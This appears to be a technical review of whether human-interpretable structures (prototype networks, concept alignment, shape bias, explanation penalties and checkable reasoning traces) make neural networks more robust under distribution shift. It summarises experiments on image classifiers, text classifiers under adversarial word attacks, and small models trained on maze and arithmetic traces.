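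An attempt counted as successful if it worked for any of the five best-matching prototypes. On 200 photographs, attempts succeeded 99.5% of the time with one network and 93.0% with a larger one. Noise aimed at the predicted species instead reduced accuracy to zero, so the prototype layer gave no protection against this kind of attack. Training on attacked images reduced the success rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 76% to 56% and from 80% to 59%.

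In their second experiment, which needed no attacker, they saved the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as heavily compressed JPEG files and left the other 100 species alone. The compression leaves marks that people hardly notice. Three ProtoPNets scored 80% to 82% on test photographs treated in the same way, but only 45% to 50% on the original, uncompressed photographs. The photographs of the untouched species were the same in both tests, so the whole loss came from the compressed species, where accuracy must have dropped by roughly 63 to 72 points.

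The networks had learned to use the compression marks as a shortcut for deciding which half of the species to consider. A person reading the explanation would have seen a bird's head matched to a similar head, with no sign that compression mattered. The experiment did not test an ordinary network, which might have failed just as badly, so it is better evidence against the explanations than against the robustness of prototypes.

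Randomly compressing half of the images during training, regardless of species, brought accuracy on the originals back to between 76% and 78%. Networks trained without the shortcut scored 76% to 80%, so the loss of accuracy that Hoffmann and colleagues describe is small.

Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues tested simpler image changes in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022). When they cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of the three closest ProtoPNet prototypes came from other species. When they rotated it by 25 degrees, one of the closest was a piece of background from an image of another species. ProtoTree, which arranges about a tenth as many prototypes in a decision tree, kept the same matches. ProtoPNet remained less stable even when trained on the same altered images as ProtoTree. The researchers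 suspect that ProtoTree is more stable because its fewer prototypes lie further apart, but the two models were also built on different pretrained networks. The paper illustrates the failure with only one bird and gives no failure rate.

ProtoTree, the steadier model, was harder for people to understand. Fifteen participants saw the prototypes behind ten classes of everyday images and guessed the class correctly 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. They rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as fully useful.

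Distance to the nearest prototype might at least help identify unfamiliar inputs. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested this with a ProtoPNet trained on photographs of 150 bird species. Images of house numbers were further from their nearest prototype than photographs of the trained species in 95.8% of random pairs. For photographs of other bird species, the figure was only 69.1%, where chance would give 50%. Distance is therefore least reliable for inputs that resemble the training data, which are also the ones a user is most likely to submit by mistake.

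### Three designs on four datasets

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compared ProtoPNet with two later designs, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes. PIP-Net trains each internal feature to act as a prototype, rather than storing prototypes and measuring distance from them. The test combined slight changes in brightness, contrast and colour with noise, blur and light compression, and measured how far the prototype matches moved.

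ProtoPNet's prototypes mostly captured simple colours and shapes instead of parts such as wings. They were less stable on NICO, a set of animal photographs with only ten classes, than on datasets of 200 bird species or 196 car models. Schlinge and colleagues infer that ProtoPNet learns simpler features when the task is easier. ProtoPool was more stable than ProtoPNet on NICO and on a task of predicting animals' attributes.

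PIP-Net was the most stable overall, as expected, since its training rewards it for assigning matching patches in two altered versions of each image to the same prototype. An ordinary network can also learn from altered pairs, so this stability may have little to do with prototypes. Even in PIP-Net, a single prototype tended to respond to several different parts of the bird across the test set.

ProtoPool shares prototypes between species, and on the bird images its prototypes overlapped the background more than those of the other designs. Schlinge and colleagues point out that backgrounds are common to many species and so make natural shared prototypes. Sharing prototypes may therefore not restore the advantage of shared concepts.

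The NICO test images also had different backgrounds from the training images. ProtoPNet scored 90.0%, ProtoPool 89.9% and PIP-Net 91.4%. These scores are good, but they can't show that prototypes helped, because there is no ordinary network or test on familiar backgrounds to compare them with.

### Removing confounded prototypes by hand

Chen and colleagues proposed a method that automatically deletes background prototypes after training. When Schlinge and colleagues tested it on the bird dataset, it deleted about 108 of 2,000 prototypes, and accuracy went from 70.2% to 69.1%, which is within the variation between runs. The remaining prototypes overlapped the background about as much as before, and the predicted classes were no more stable.

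Bontempelli and colleagues have people judge prototypes more directly. A person looks at the training images that each prototype matches best and marks any prototype that has learned a confound, such as a blue square added to every photograph of one species. The software cuts out the region containing the confound and retrains the network with a penalty for any prototype that resembles it. This repeats until the person finds nothing more to mark. One judgement about blue squares applies to every image, so the person doesn't have to mark the irrelevant pixels in each photograph. The researchers report better results than rival methods with a fraction of the labelling effort.

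*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a faster method that keeps deleted prototypes from returning, without retraining. To test it, the researchers trained a model on bird photographs with added orange patches and confirmed that some prototypes responded to the patches. They then recruited 31 people online, who removed 80.8 confounded prototypes on average in 33.6 minutes. Accuracy on validation data stayed the same or rose slightly.

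That result shows that ordinary users can make such edits with little effort. To show that the edits also make a model more robust, researchers need a test in which the shortcut no longer holds. Enouen and Galhotra ran such a test, and removing marked prototypes from PIP-Net helped only slightly.

Bontempelli and colleagues reason that a confound can affect the answer only if some prototype responds to it. This is true in the sense that the last layer receives only similarity scores. But in the JPEG experiment, the confound changed the scores of prototypes that showed heads, which are legitimate features. A person inspecting those prototypes would have found no orange patch or blue square, and deleting every affected prototype would have removed the useful ones as well.

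### Prototypes for text

Prototype networks did better in a closely controlled test on text. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) replaced the final layer of three language models (BART, BERT and ELECTRA) with a comparison between the input and learned prototypes of whole texts. The controls were the ordinary versions of these models, with the same data and frozen layers. The models sorted film reviews into positive and negative, news articles into four topics, and encyclopedia entries into nine categories.

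Five attack programs then altered the texts in ways meant to preserve their meaning. The table gives the share of attacks that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, averaged over the three models and three tasks.

| Attack | Typical change | Ordinary models | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Words replaced to fit the context | 35% | 19% |
| DeepWordBug | Altered characters | 58% | 29% |
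| TextBugger | Deletions, among other edits | 53% | 32% |
| PWWS | Substituted words | 67% | 47% |
| TextFooler | Synonyms | 85% | 62% |

Prototypes helped in all 45 combinations of model, task and attack. They roughly halved the success rate of attacks that changed characters, and reduced that of synonym attacks by a smaller proportion. The explanations also sometimes made a failure easy to understand. When an attack changed "saint" to "street" in an entry about a Welsh saint, the model's answer changed from the category for people to the one for places, and the best-matching prototypes changed too.

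The results in the table somewhat favor prototype networks, because Sourati and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most robust results. They also ran a second test with altered texts that had already fooled other models. With the best settings, prototype networks beat ordinary models in 93.7% of comparisons, but the average across all settings was only 31.2%. Ordinary models trained on altered texts beat prototype networks in 71.2% of comparisons, although this training requires extra data.

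The settings that mattered most were the number of prototypes and the weight on the clustering loss, which pulls every training text close to a prototype. Networks with only two prototypes were less robust than those with four or more, and a heavy clustering weight also removed much of the benefit. Sourati and colleagues think that tight clustering leaves too little variety in the internal representations. The network may have discarded differences that would help it classify an altered text. This is plausible, but their supporting measurements are hard to interpret because the spread of the transformed distances was larger under tight clustering.

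### Comparison with examples, or human meaning?

The results on text could come from comparing inputs with stored points or from those points meaning something to people. *Diverse prototypical ensembles* help separate the two explanations because they still compare inputs with stored points but don't require those points to mean anything to people.

In To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, the researchers train an ordinary network, freeze it, and replace its last layer with 15 prototypes per class. Each prototype $p_y$ starts as random numbers and represents a whole input instead of a part. With $D$ as the distance between an input's features $h$ and a prototype, one set of prototypes gives class $y$ the probability

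$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-D(h,\,p_y)}}{\sum_k e^{-D(h,\,p_k)}},$$

and the model averages the 15 sets. Each set learns from a different random sample of held-out data, with a penalty for resembling earlier prototypes of the same class. Training never replaces a prototype with a real example.

Part of any improvement could come from the held-out data, so a useful control is deep feature reweighting, which retrains an ordinary linear last layer on balanced held-out data. The table shows accuracy on the worst subgroup when the method has no subgroup labels to learn from.

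| Dataset | Original network | Retrained linear layer | Prototype ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Celebrity photographs (hair colour) | 57.6% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| Toxic comments | 63.2% | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Objects on changed backgrounds | 76.8% | 74.4% | 87.9% |

Retraining accounts for 20 of the 22 points gained on Waterbirds, but little or none of the gain on the last two datasets. The benefit also shrinks when the original network is stronger. With longer training and more varied images, the ensemble gained less than two points on changed backgrounds, and accuracy on toxic comments fell slightly.

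In a separate comparison on Waterbirds, the best of three other ways of combining classifiers came within half a point of the prototypes, and the other two were about two points behind. On a dataset whose test images show unfamiliar kinds of animal, the prototypes reached 63% and the other three methods reached at most 47%. Using 15 prototypes per class instead of one improved worst-group accuracy by only 3.7% on average, so variety was a small part of the effect. The method can also lower average accuracy, which fell from 95.0% to 89.8% on the celebrity photographs in a version that used subgroup labels.

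To and colleagues gave the prototypes human meanings only after training, by asking ChatGPT to describe the ten images closest to each one. One group consisted mainly of gulls standing upright. Another mixed bird and background, with forest songbirds photographed at beaches or near people. Someone cleaning up the model might well delete that second prototype, but it could be what helps the model recognize landbirds in unusual places.

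The study by Sourati and colleagues supports the same conclusion. One term in its training objective pulled each prototype towards a real text so that people could interpret it, and changing that term's weight had no noticeable effect on robustness. The gains therefore seem to come more from comparing inputs with stored points than from people being able to interpret those points. A direct test would be to replace each prototype in To and colleagues' ensembles with the nearest real image and measure worst-group accuracy again.

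## Softer ways of imposing human concepts

A concept bottleneck gives a network human concepts and also forces every answer through a narrow layer. Some training methods supply human concepts without the layer, which helps to show the effect of the concepts alone.

### Teaching a network what people find alike

A typical image classifier represents pictures of lizards as similar to pictures of some plants and fruits, because their colours, textures or backgrounds match, whereas people group lizards with other animals. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained networks to group images more like people do.

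They started with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people who had seen three images at a time and picked the odd one out. A network can take the same test. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between its internal descriptions of images $i$ and $j$, it pairs those two, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, with probability

$$P(\{i,j\})=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

With similarities of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the network picks the most similar pair with probability 0.67.

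The human answers cover only 1,854 images, so the researchers used a large image-text model as a teacher to extend them. They learned a single linear transformation of the teacher's image representations that made its choices resemble people's. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing gives 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%. The teacher then judged ten million new triplets of ImageNet images, producing a dataset called AligNet. The researchers trained other pretrained networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving their weights far from the starting values. This training did not narrow any layer or assign names to units.

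The researchers tested each network by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its features. Every network improved on BREEDS, a set of four benchmarks where the training and test pictures show different subtypes of the same class, such as different breeds of dog. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that tend to fool networks more than people, the gains reached 9.5 percentage points.

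In the supplement to the paper's preprint, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report an average gain of 2.6 points across models and several ImageNet test sets. The average gain was 5.6 points on ImageNet-A, 1.8 on corrupted images and 1.4 on drawings, sculptures and other renditions. But one of the test sets is the ordinary ImageNet test with corrected labels, and the gain there was 1.5 points. The networks therefore gained about as much on corruptions and renditions as on familiar images, so only the ImageNet-A result looks like extra robustness. Among the stronger networks, SigLIP models became slightly worse on corruptions and renditions, and the effect on these test sets was negligible or negative for the newer SigLIP2.

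Human judgments may account for only part of these gains, because the networks also learned from a strong teacher. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran a control with the same teacher but without the transformation that aligned it with human judgments. They tested it on classification from one labelled example per class, where the full method had improved 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. The control produced most of the improvement, and the human judgments added a small but statistically significant amount. They don't report this control for the shifted test sets, where it would be most relevant to out-of-distribution generalization.

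They do point out that some of the trained networks beat the teacher on one BREEDS benchmark, which they consider suggestive evidence that the human part matters. BREEDS consists of ImageNet pictures, so another possible explanation is that the triplets included the test breeds, without labels but already grouped with the training breeds.

The human data changed what the networks treated as similar. The researchers picked pairs of images on which the aligned network and the control disagreed most, and asked 49 people how similar the images' contents were. The people's ratings correlated at 0.64 with the aligned network's similarities and −0.12 with the control's. But when the researchers fine-tuned two networks directly on the human answers, without a teacher, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet nearly always fell, apparently because the networks overfitted to the small set of images.

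Agreement with people may improve interpretability more than accuracy. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares six vision models and finds that agreement with people's coarse similarity judgments correlates strongly with how interpretable a model is. Interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on either of two benchmarks, but with only six models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be significant.

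### Shape, texture and repainted photographs

People recognize a cat by its outline even when an image shows it with elephant skin instead of fur, but networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tried to change this by repainting ImageNet photographs in the styles of various paintings, which preserves outlines but makes texture nearly useless for identifying the object. Networks trained on these pictures relied more on shape and also classified noisy and blurry images more accurately. Many researchers concluded that relying on shape had made the networks more robust.

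Repainting also makes the training data much more varied, which could explain the result just as well. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations with edge maps, which are line drawings that software extracts from photographs. These drawings show shape without texture or painting style.

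The researchers used 20 ImageNet classes. They trained every network except the baseline first on altered pictures, then on a mixture of these and ordinary photographs. The networks all scored about 87% on clean photographs. The middle columns below show how often each network followed the shape or the texture in 100 pictures combining one object's shape with another's texture. The last column gives the average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption.

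| Training pictures | Followed shape | Followed texture | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from the variety of styles and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Training on edge maps made the network follow shape four times as often as the baseline, but its accuracy on corrupted images fell by almost three points. Repainting the same edge maps in various styles raised accuracy by about ten points. The most robust network followed shape in only 22 pictures.

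They also found that ordinary networks already contain features that survive corruption but give them little weight. Using blurred images to adjust only the scales and offsets in the normalization layers raised accuracy on such images from 43.0% to 77.3%. The same adjustment with repainted images roughly doubled the number of answers that followed shape. Because each network was adjusted on the type of image used in its test, these results don't measure robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. They do suggest that a network can contain a human-like feature without relying on it.

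*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) likewise warns against crediting shape bias for improvements that come with data augmentation. However, in *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025), early training on silhouettes increased shape bias and significantly improved accuracy on a collection of 17 out-of-distribution datasets. Some of these datasets consist of sketches or silhouettes, which show little more than an object's outline. Shape bias could well help with such images without helping against blur or noise.

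### Penalties for relying on the wrong words

In the sentence "a gorgeous film set in Rome", a person would mark "gorgeous" as the reason for calling the review positive. A classifier might use "Rome" if the training set happened to praise films set there. *Explanation regularization* discourages this by adding a second term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{explanation}}.$$

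The second term compares the words people marked with an estimate of how much each word influenced the answer. Researchers have applied the same idea to images, using marked regions instead of words.

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, compared 18 versions of the penalty, combining three ways of estimating influence with six ways of measuring the mismatch. None significantly improved accuracy on the short film reviews used in training. On longer film reviews from another dataset, the model scored 89.8% without a penalty and between 74.7% and 96.7% with one. In a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the model scored 46.2 out of 100 on an unfamiliar dataset without a penalty and between 40.9 and 55.3 with one. The version that scored 55.3 did worse than the unpenalized model on the long film reviews. Each figure averages only three training runs, and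 the unpenalized model's results on long reviews had a standard deviation of almost seven points.

With the best-performing kinds of penalty, a general dictionary of emotional words worked about as well on unfamiliar datasets as words marked separately for each review.

Researchers usually credit such gains to models relying more on the words that people marked. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) point out in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* that earlier work had not carefully checked this explanation, and they check it with 15 training runs per method. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

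| Training | Short film reviews (familiar) | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Strict penalty, attention in all layers | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Strict penalty, gradients | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

The ordinary penalty in the second row acts on attention, the weights with which a layer combines information from different words. It slightly improved results on all four unfamiliar datasets, mainly because fewer runs went badly wrong. It also raised the score for agreement between the last layer's attention and the marked words from 35.6 to 78.6. But when agreement was measured by a method that traces influence through the whole network, the score was 58.5 without the penalty and 58.4 with it. The penalty changed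 the attention it acted on, but the network as a whole still used much the same words. Training with a penalty that favours random words could show whether the marks contributed to the small gains.

The strict penalties pushed the explanation loss close to its minimum. When they covered the whole network, the models relied more on the marked words, but their scores fell on every dataset. When the penalties applied to attention in all layers, scores fell by 3.3 points on familiar reviews and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on unfamiliar ones, so the model became less accurate overall but not more fragile. When they applied to gradients, scores fell by 2.8 points on familiar reviews and by 4 to 15 points on unfamiliar ones, so the model became clearly less robust.

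The quality of the marks may partly explain this, since the important words in the training reviews were marked using a rule of thumb. Ferreira and colleagues also tested only one pretrained model on one task. Their results still undermine the usual explanation for the gains, because the models that improved had hardly changed which words they relied on.

### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

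A bottleneck admits only the concepts on a list. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* does the reverse, blocking the concepts on a list and admitting everything else. Researchers first look for directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to something they can describe. They then fine-tune the model for a new task while removing the unwanted directions. If $h$ is the internal state and $v$ is an unwanted direction of length 1, the simplest form of removal is

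$$h' = h-(v\cdot h)\,v.$$

For $h=(3,4)$ and $v=(1,0)$, this leaves $(0,4)$. The model can't reduce its training error by using the removed component, so fine-tuning creates no pressure to rely on that component more. This requires only a description of what each direction represents, not new examples or labels for the shortcut.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) applies the method to medical text. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Rao and colleagues used to name image concepts, splits the model's activity into many units. From the passages that activate each unit most strongly, a second language model describes the unit's concept and labels it as relevant to the task or as an artifact such as boilerplate. It also generates medical keywords, which the software uses to search a database of diagnostic codes. The language model may assign only codes that the search returns,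 so it cannot invent any.

A language model therefore judges which concepts are legitimate, and its mistakes could remove useful ones. Boilerplate could also affect predictions again through other directions that partly encode it, as scenery did when Enouen and Galhotra retrained their edited bird classifier. A test of the method would need records from hospitals that use different templates. It would also need a control that removes the same number of random directions, because a gain might come simply from restricting what fine-tuning can change.

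### Separating content from constraint

Human content seems to help most when it tells a network how familiar classes extend to unfamiliar cases. Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a network from random weights using only the AligNet triplets. It matched the pretrained networks on two of the four BREEDS benchmarks but was far behind them on the ImageNet variants. The triplets evidently teach a network that different breeds belong together, which is what BREEDS tests, but they don't replace the visual skills that pretraining provides. Edge maps likewise contain no information about how blur changes a photograph.

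Teaching a network human concepts also doesn't by itself stop it from using a shortcut. An aligned image model can still encode which scanner produced an X-ray, and Ferreira and colleagues' classifiers satisfied the penalty on attention while relying on much the same words as before. This fits the results for KnoBo, where adding the bottleneck to the medical concept labels helped mainly when the shortcut was the source of the image. But a strict constraint also blocks useful information that the human labels leave out. The strict word penalties lowered accuracy even on familiar reviews, much as an incomplete concept list does in a bottleneck.

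These methods differ in too many other ways to compare directly. A cleaner experiment would train four networks on the same images, two with human concepts and two with arbitrary codes that predict the answer equally well. In each pair, one network would use the concepts or codes as a bottleneck, and the other would learn to predict them as a side task. If human concepts helped on shifted images as much without the bottleneck as with it, developers could get the benefit without losing the information that a bottleneck discards.

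## Experiments with reasoning traces that can be checked

Swapping reasoning traces between problems comes close to the matched control that most of the image experiments lack. If the meaning of the steps helps a model generalize, a model trained with each problem's own trace should do better on unfamiliar problems than one trained with swapped traces.

Researchers often make this comparison with small models and formal problems, such as mazes or generated arithmetic, because a program can check every step and researchers can corrupt the training traces however they like. Training from scratch also ensures that the model did not learn the task from unknown earlier data. However, these models are tiny by current standards and write formal records. Experiments with them can show whether a trace has to be valid, but collecting human ratings of traces requires models that write ordinary language.

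### Search logs for mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through 30 × 30 grids of free cells and walls. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each cell $n$ on the list the score

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n).$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start, and $h(n)$ is the number of steps that would remain if there were no walls. A cell four steps from the start, with the goal two columns and three rows away, scores 4 + 5 = 9. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest score and adds its free neighbours to the list, until it reaches the goal. The trace logs every cell that the algorithm adds or explores, with its coordinates, $g(n)$ and $h(n)$. A checker can replay the trace and find the first illegal step.

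The researchers built two training sets of 500,000 maze problems each. One used Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops. The other placed walls at random, as in an earlier project called Searchformer, so its mazes can have loops. For each set, they trained one model on correct search logs and another on the same logs swapped between problems, so the second model saw a maze, a search log for a different maze, and then a correct path through the first maze. They trained one more model on Wilson mazes and their paths without any logs.

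The table shows how often each model found a path to the goal without crossing a wall, even if it wasn't the shortest path. Depth-first mazes have long corridors and no loops. Drunkard mazes are caves that a random walk has carved out of solid wall.

| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no trace | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
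| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

Training on logs raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10% to about 80%. Accuracy rose just as much when the logs described the wrong maze, although the models trained on those swapped logs never wrote a valid log.

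Swapped traces led by 33 points on Drunkard mazes, 95.4% to 62.1%, but the same two models were also 33 points apart on the kind of maze they had trained on. When the researchers repeated the comparison from a different random start, the gap was about 22 points on both kinds. Swapped traces therefore made these models more accurate in general, but not clearly more robust. The Wilson-trained models are better evidence of a robustness gain, because they were almost equally accurate on familiar mazes but scored 11.7% and 0.0% on Drunkard mazes. Even the better of the two failed on most Drunkard mazes, however, and the repeat runs cover only the Searchformer-style models.

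Models that learned from correct logs also did not always produce right answers and valid logs together. In 7% to 8% of their responses, the log followed every rule of A*, but the model then wrote a different path from the one found in the log. In a separate test, a model trained on Wilson mazes with logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of its correct paths came with a valid log. It solved 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 51.8% of its correct paths for those mazes came with a valid log.

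Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not reliably increase the share of correct paths that had valid traces. On Drunkard mazes, it raised the accuracy of the Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces from 62.1% to 91.2%, but that share fell from 85.2% to 45.7%. In the Wilson-trained model, the share rose slightly on familiar mazes.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tried swapping only some of the logs in a smaller training set. As the share of swapped logs grew, accuracy first fell and then rose, until the model trained only on swapped logs matched or beat the one trained only on correct logs. They infer that the consistency of traces matters more than their correctness. One possible reason is that a model can learn to use logs that are always right or ignore logs that are always wrong, but has trouble when only half of them are right.

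Swapped traces had no such advantage in a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the traces written out in English. Trained on paths alone, it solved 99.7% of new Wilson mazes, 78.2% of depth-first mazes and 61.5% of Drunkard mazes. With correct traces it solved 100.0%, 99.3% and 53.4%, and with swapped traces 98.0%, 76.6% and 38.1%. Correct traces therefore helped greatly on depth-first mazes, which have long corridors, but hurt on the cave-like Drunkard mazes. The researchers consider these results largely consistent with their others, since swapped traces still raised accuracy far above that of the model before fine-tuning. But training on paths alone raised it further on every kind of maze except Searchformer-style ones, where both scored below 1%. The model may have seen maze problems in pretraining, which would explain why it needed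 no traces for Wilson mazes.

### Derivations for generated word problems

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) applied the same swap to arithmetic and got a different result. They used iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems and records which quantities depend on which. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh has.

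All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs in total, which leaves a remainder of 16. The marsh then has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which leaves 14. This counts as five operations in the study, one for each quantity in the solution.

Each sentence in a trace defines one quantity. A valid trace must be readable by the checker, use only quantities it has already defined, contain no arithmetic errors, compute each quantity from the inputs the problem prescribes, and end with the quantity in the question.

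The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. Besides correct and swapped traces, they used traces with the words and numbers in the first sentences shuffled. The shuffling always covers whole sentences, so the "10%" version affects about 21% of the text.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
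|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The right answer is zero for about 15% of these problems, because once a factor is zero, every later product is zero. A program that always answered zero would do about as well as the swapped model at 20 operations. In the maze study, a wrong trace was far better than no trace, but here it was slightly worse.

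The swapped model's 81.7% accuracy on familiar lengths comes mostly from short problems. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, 57% of those with nine and 20% of those with fifteen. Throughout, it wrote derivations about other problems. When asked about fish bones, for example, it wrote a derivation about canned peas.

The model with 10% scrambling matched the correct-trace model at every length, although none of its traces passed the checker. It may still have needed meaningful steps, because it wrote most of the derivation in readable sentences after the scrambled opening, and the scrambled part contained the right kinds of names and numbers. Its results show that some steps can be unreadable without lowering accuracy, but scores fell with 30% and 50% scrambling.

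### How often a right answer has a wrong derivation

Even the model trained only on correct traces often wrote invalid ones on hard problems. Among its correct answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% on those with 20, and 31.6% on those with 23.

The last figure comes from the training run behind the study's main results, in which 2,376 of 4,096 answers were correct and 750 of those had an invalid trace. Per 1,000 of the hardest problems, this gives:

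| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 397 | 27 |
| Invalid trace | 183 | 393 |

Of the 580 right answers, 183 (31.6%) had an invalid trace. A second run with the same settings gave only 473 right answers per 1,000, but about 32% of them again had an invalid trace. Training for twice as long gave 585 right answers, of which about 29% had an invalid trace.

The same table is more reassuring for someone who can check the traces, because 94% of answers with valid traces were right (397 of 424), compared with 32% of those with invalid traces (183 of 576). The other 27 valid traces passed the check despite leading to wrong answers because the checker confirms which inputs a step uses but not how the step combines them.

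A reader who looked only at the trace would miss many of the errors. Of the 183 invalid traces with right answers, about 89 had a flaw visible in the trace itself, usually a symbol or phrase that the checker could not interpret. The other 94 looked sound, and a reader could find the error only by comparing the trace with the problem.

But 31.6% probably overstates how often this would happen in ordinary arithmetic. In about 57 of those 94 cases, the wrong quantity happened to have the right value or give the same result, and in 29 more, a later step multiplied the error by zero. Both are common when quantities can take only 23 values and many of the quantities are zero. The checker is also strict. It rejected one trace, from a problem where every quantity was zero, only because the model wrote a capital U after defining a lowercase u. The rise from 0.5% to 31.6% is better evidence than the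 final level, because the checker and the arithmetic stayed the same throughout.

The traces can also contain a shortcut. In iGSM's training problems, the question always asks for the last quantity in the chain, and a model can learn a habit of computing towards it. Earlier researchers had noted that models trained on iGSM compute only what the question needs, and took this as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. At 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in problems with more irrelevant sentences it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities lay on the way to the old question's answer. The model still selected the right steps most of the time, so the habit explains only part of its apparent planning.

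### Why the two studies disagree

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the test problems are hard in different ways. A cave has an unfamiliar layout but fits in the same 30 × 30 grid as the training mazes. A longer word problem needs more calculations, each of which depends on an earlier result.

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent calculations it can do before it writes something down. Once it has written an intermediate result, such as "21", later tokens can start from that value. A trace about another problem provides more tokens, and so more computation, but it contains none of the intermediate results that the current problem needs. This fits the swapped iGSM model's success on problems of up to four operations and its failure on long ones.

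Extra tokens can still help when a task splits into independent parts. The iGSM researchers cite earlier work in which meaningless filler tokens could almost replace written steps on such a task, but not on tasks that had to be done in order. Solving a maze may be partly a task of independent parts, since a network can examine many cells at once. The model also writes its path through the maze one move at a time, so it can keep track of its position in the answer itself, whereas an iGSM answer is a single number.

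The second difference is how unfamiliar the trace becomes. Longer iGSM problems need more sentences, but of a familiar kind. A correct log for a cave, however, has to differ from any log for a maze without loops, whereas a swapped log can look the same whatever the maze. The Wilson-trained model with correct traces apparently could not adapt its logs in this way. On 100 empty grids, where the start and goal lay in open space, it found a path in only five, and it often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. The Searchformer-style model with correct traces produced a malformed log in 31% of its responses, compared with 4% for the one with swapped traces. Having to produce a log that fits the maze may have given these models an additional way to fail.

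Another iGSM result supports this second explanation. The researchers trained a model on longer valid traces, which computed every quantity in the problem whether or not it was needed. At 15 operations this model was less accurate than the standard model (86.5% versus 98.8%). At 23 operations it scored 68.7% and a second run scored 67.0%, compared with 47.3% to 58.5% for the three runs with standard traces. Familiarity with long traces may have helped, although Puduppully and colleagues treat differences of about ten points at this length as noise.

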